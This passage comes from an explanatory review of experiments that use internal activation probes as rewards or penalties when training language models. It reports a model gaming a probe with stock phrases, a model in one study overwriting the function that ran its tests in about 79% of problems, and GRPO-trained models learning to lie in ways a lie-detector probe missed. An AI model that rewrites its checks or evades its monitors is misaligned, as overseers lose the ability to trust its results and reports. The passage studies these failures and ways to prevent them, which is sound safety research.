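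The cause seems to have been a confound in the probe's training text, where correct solutions often contained phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such markers. Before training on the probe, 15% of the model's answers contained at least three of them, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, the model used at least three in every answer, and the correlation was 0.03.

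They also claim that training turned the probe's direction into one that could steer accuracy. After the first run, pushing along it gave an accuracy 8.3 percentage points higher than a random push of the same size. But it raised accuracy only from 23.7% without any push to 25.3%, so most of the gap came from the random push lowering accuracy. At twice the strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one. With so few test cases, this is weak evidence of a change.

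The same probe was useful under lighter optimisation. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per puzzle from the original model and kept the one with the highest probe reading, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. This selection can exploit only the probe errors that appear among the 16 answers, whereas training can make a rare error common.

### Keeping the task in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's reading by the result of the exact check. A correct answer scored 1 on the check and a wrong one at most 0.1, so a wrong answer could get at most a tenth of the maximum reward, however high the probe's reading. The model's first answer to each puzzle was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% when the researchers trained on the check alone. The difference was not statistically reliable under the stricter of their two tests. The probe did no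 harm when used this way, but it added little. Developers usually have no exact check for traits such as warmth or honesty.

A probe can also serve as a penalty alongside an imperfect task reward. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, rewarding it for passing tests. A flaw let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Without any protection, the trained model cheated this way on about 79% of evaluation problems.

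The researchers then trained a probe on the original model's activations to recognise cheating, and whenever the probe flagged an answer, they applied a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. Cheating fell to 0% across three training runs, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time. For comparison, they made an artificial detector by reversing 10% of the true labels. This detector was more accurate than the probe, but cheating still averaged 15% because the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs.

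The researchers suggest that the probe may have recognised early signs of cheating. Another possible explanation is that the two detectors made different kinds of errors. Accuracy counts missed cheating and false alarms equally, but the model is rewarded for cheating only when the detector misses it. A judge model in the same study was right only about half the time during training, yet it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and penalising the model based on its verdicts still gave some protection. False alarms punish honest solutions, and models trained with less accurate detectors generally became worse programmers.

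Whether a penalty works also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Suppose cheating and successful honest attempts each earn 1 point, but the model loses the point for cheating whenever the probe catches it. If the probe catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 0.1 points on average. When honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, they earn 0.3 points on average, so training favours honesty. On harder problems, where honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, they earn 0.05 points, so training favours cheating even with the same probe. *Steering RL Training* attributes the failed run with the artificial detector to a penalty too small to make cheating earn less than honest attempts.

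### Detection, exploration and drift

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the conditions more systematically, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They used a probe to help label training data instead of adding its reading to the reward. Their dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background.

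The researchers trained the probe on 5% of the examples and simulated raters for the rest. These raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but rarely preferred a lie the probe had detected. The model's best strategy was therefore to lie without being detected, which makes this a demanding test.

They then trained models on the raters' choices, using either GRPO or DPO. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores them. With DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers, without having its own answers scored. GPT-4o classified the trained models' answers as deceptive or not. The table gives three examples, each tested on 100 prompts.

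| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose above 85% once the probe caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies, because the model learned to lie in ways the probe missed. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets the model try many answers and learn which ones earn a high reward, while DPO trains it on only two answers per question. A reward model that predicted the raters' rewards more accurately generally led to more deception, which fits this explanation.

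The third condition was how strongly training penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed nearly the same template. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. The thresholds will probably vary with the dataset, and Cundy and Gleave warn that more capable models may need fewer examples to discover what a probe misses.

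A probe has also helped reduce sycophancy, one of the traits that often changes under steering. In 2024 work cited by Cundy and Gleave, Papadatos and Freedman included a sycophancy probe in the score used to choose among several answers. Like choosing the best of 16 puzzle solutions, this optimises the probe's reading much less than reinforcement learning does.

### Reading from a frozen model

The most successful of these experiments used probes as rewards for correcting false statements. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to answer factual questions at length. Their probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Training then had four steps:

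1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. The model sees each suspicious claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both read the activations of the original model, whose parameters stay frozen.
4. The original model also judges whether the response is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores and the probe's score.

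The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training accounts for only part of this. The trained model was 10% less likely to make false claims even without being asked to check them. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves. Inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

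The improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer and the original made 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a drop on MMLU from 69.2 to 67.2. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a consistent error in its judgments could look like an improvement. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

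Using a frozen model may have helped, because the trained model could raise the reading only by writing different text. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead replaced the model that supplied the readings with the latest version after each round, so changes inside the model could raise the reading even if the text stayed the same. Freezing the model might still not have prevented the collapse, since stock phrases could also raise a frozen model's reading. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much freezing matters.

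None of these experiments scored a wide range of other traits. Prasad and colleagues checked general abilities and overall quality, but not whether the model became more sycophantic, less warm or more likely to refuse. So it is unclear whether training on a trait's reading causes fewer side effects than steering along its vector.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers should train on internal signals at all. Critics want to reserve the signals for auditing, because a signal used in training can't independently confirm that the training worked. Supporters reply that all training optimises some imperfect measure, and that only experiments can show how easily training breaks a probe. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the reward probes chose good corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model or the original, so 360 steps of training had not broken them, though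 this check covered only one training run. Cundy and Gleave recommend further monitoring with signals not used in training.
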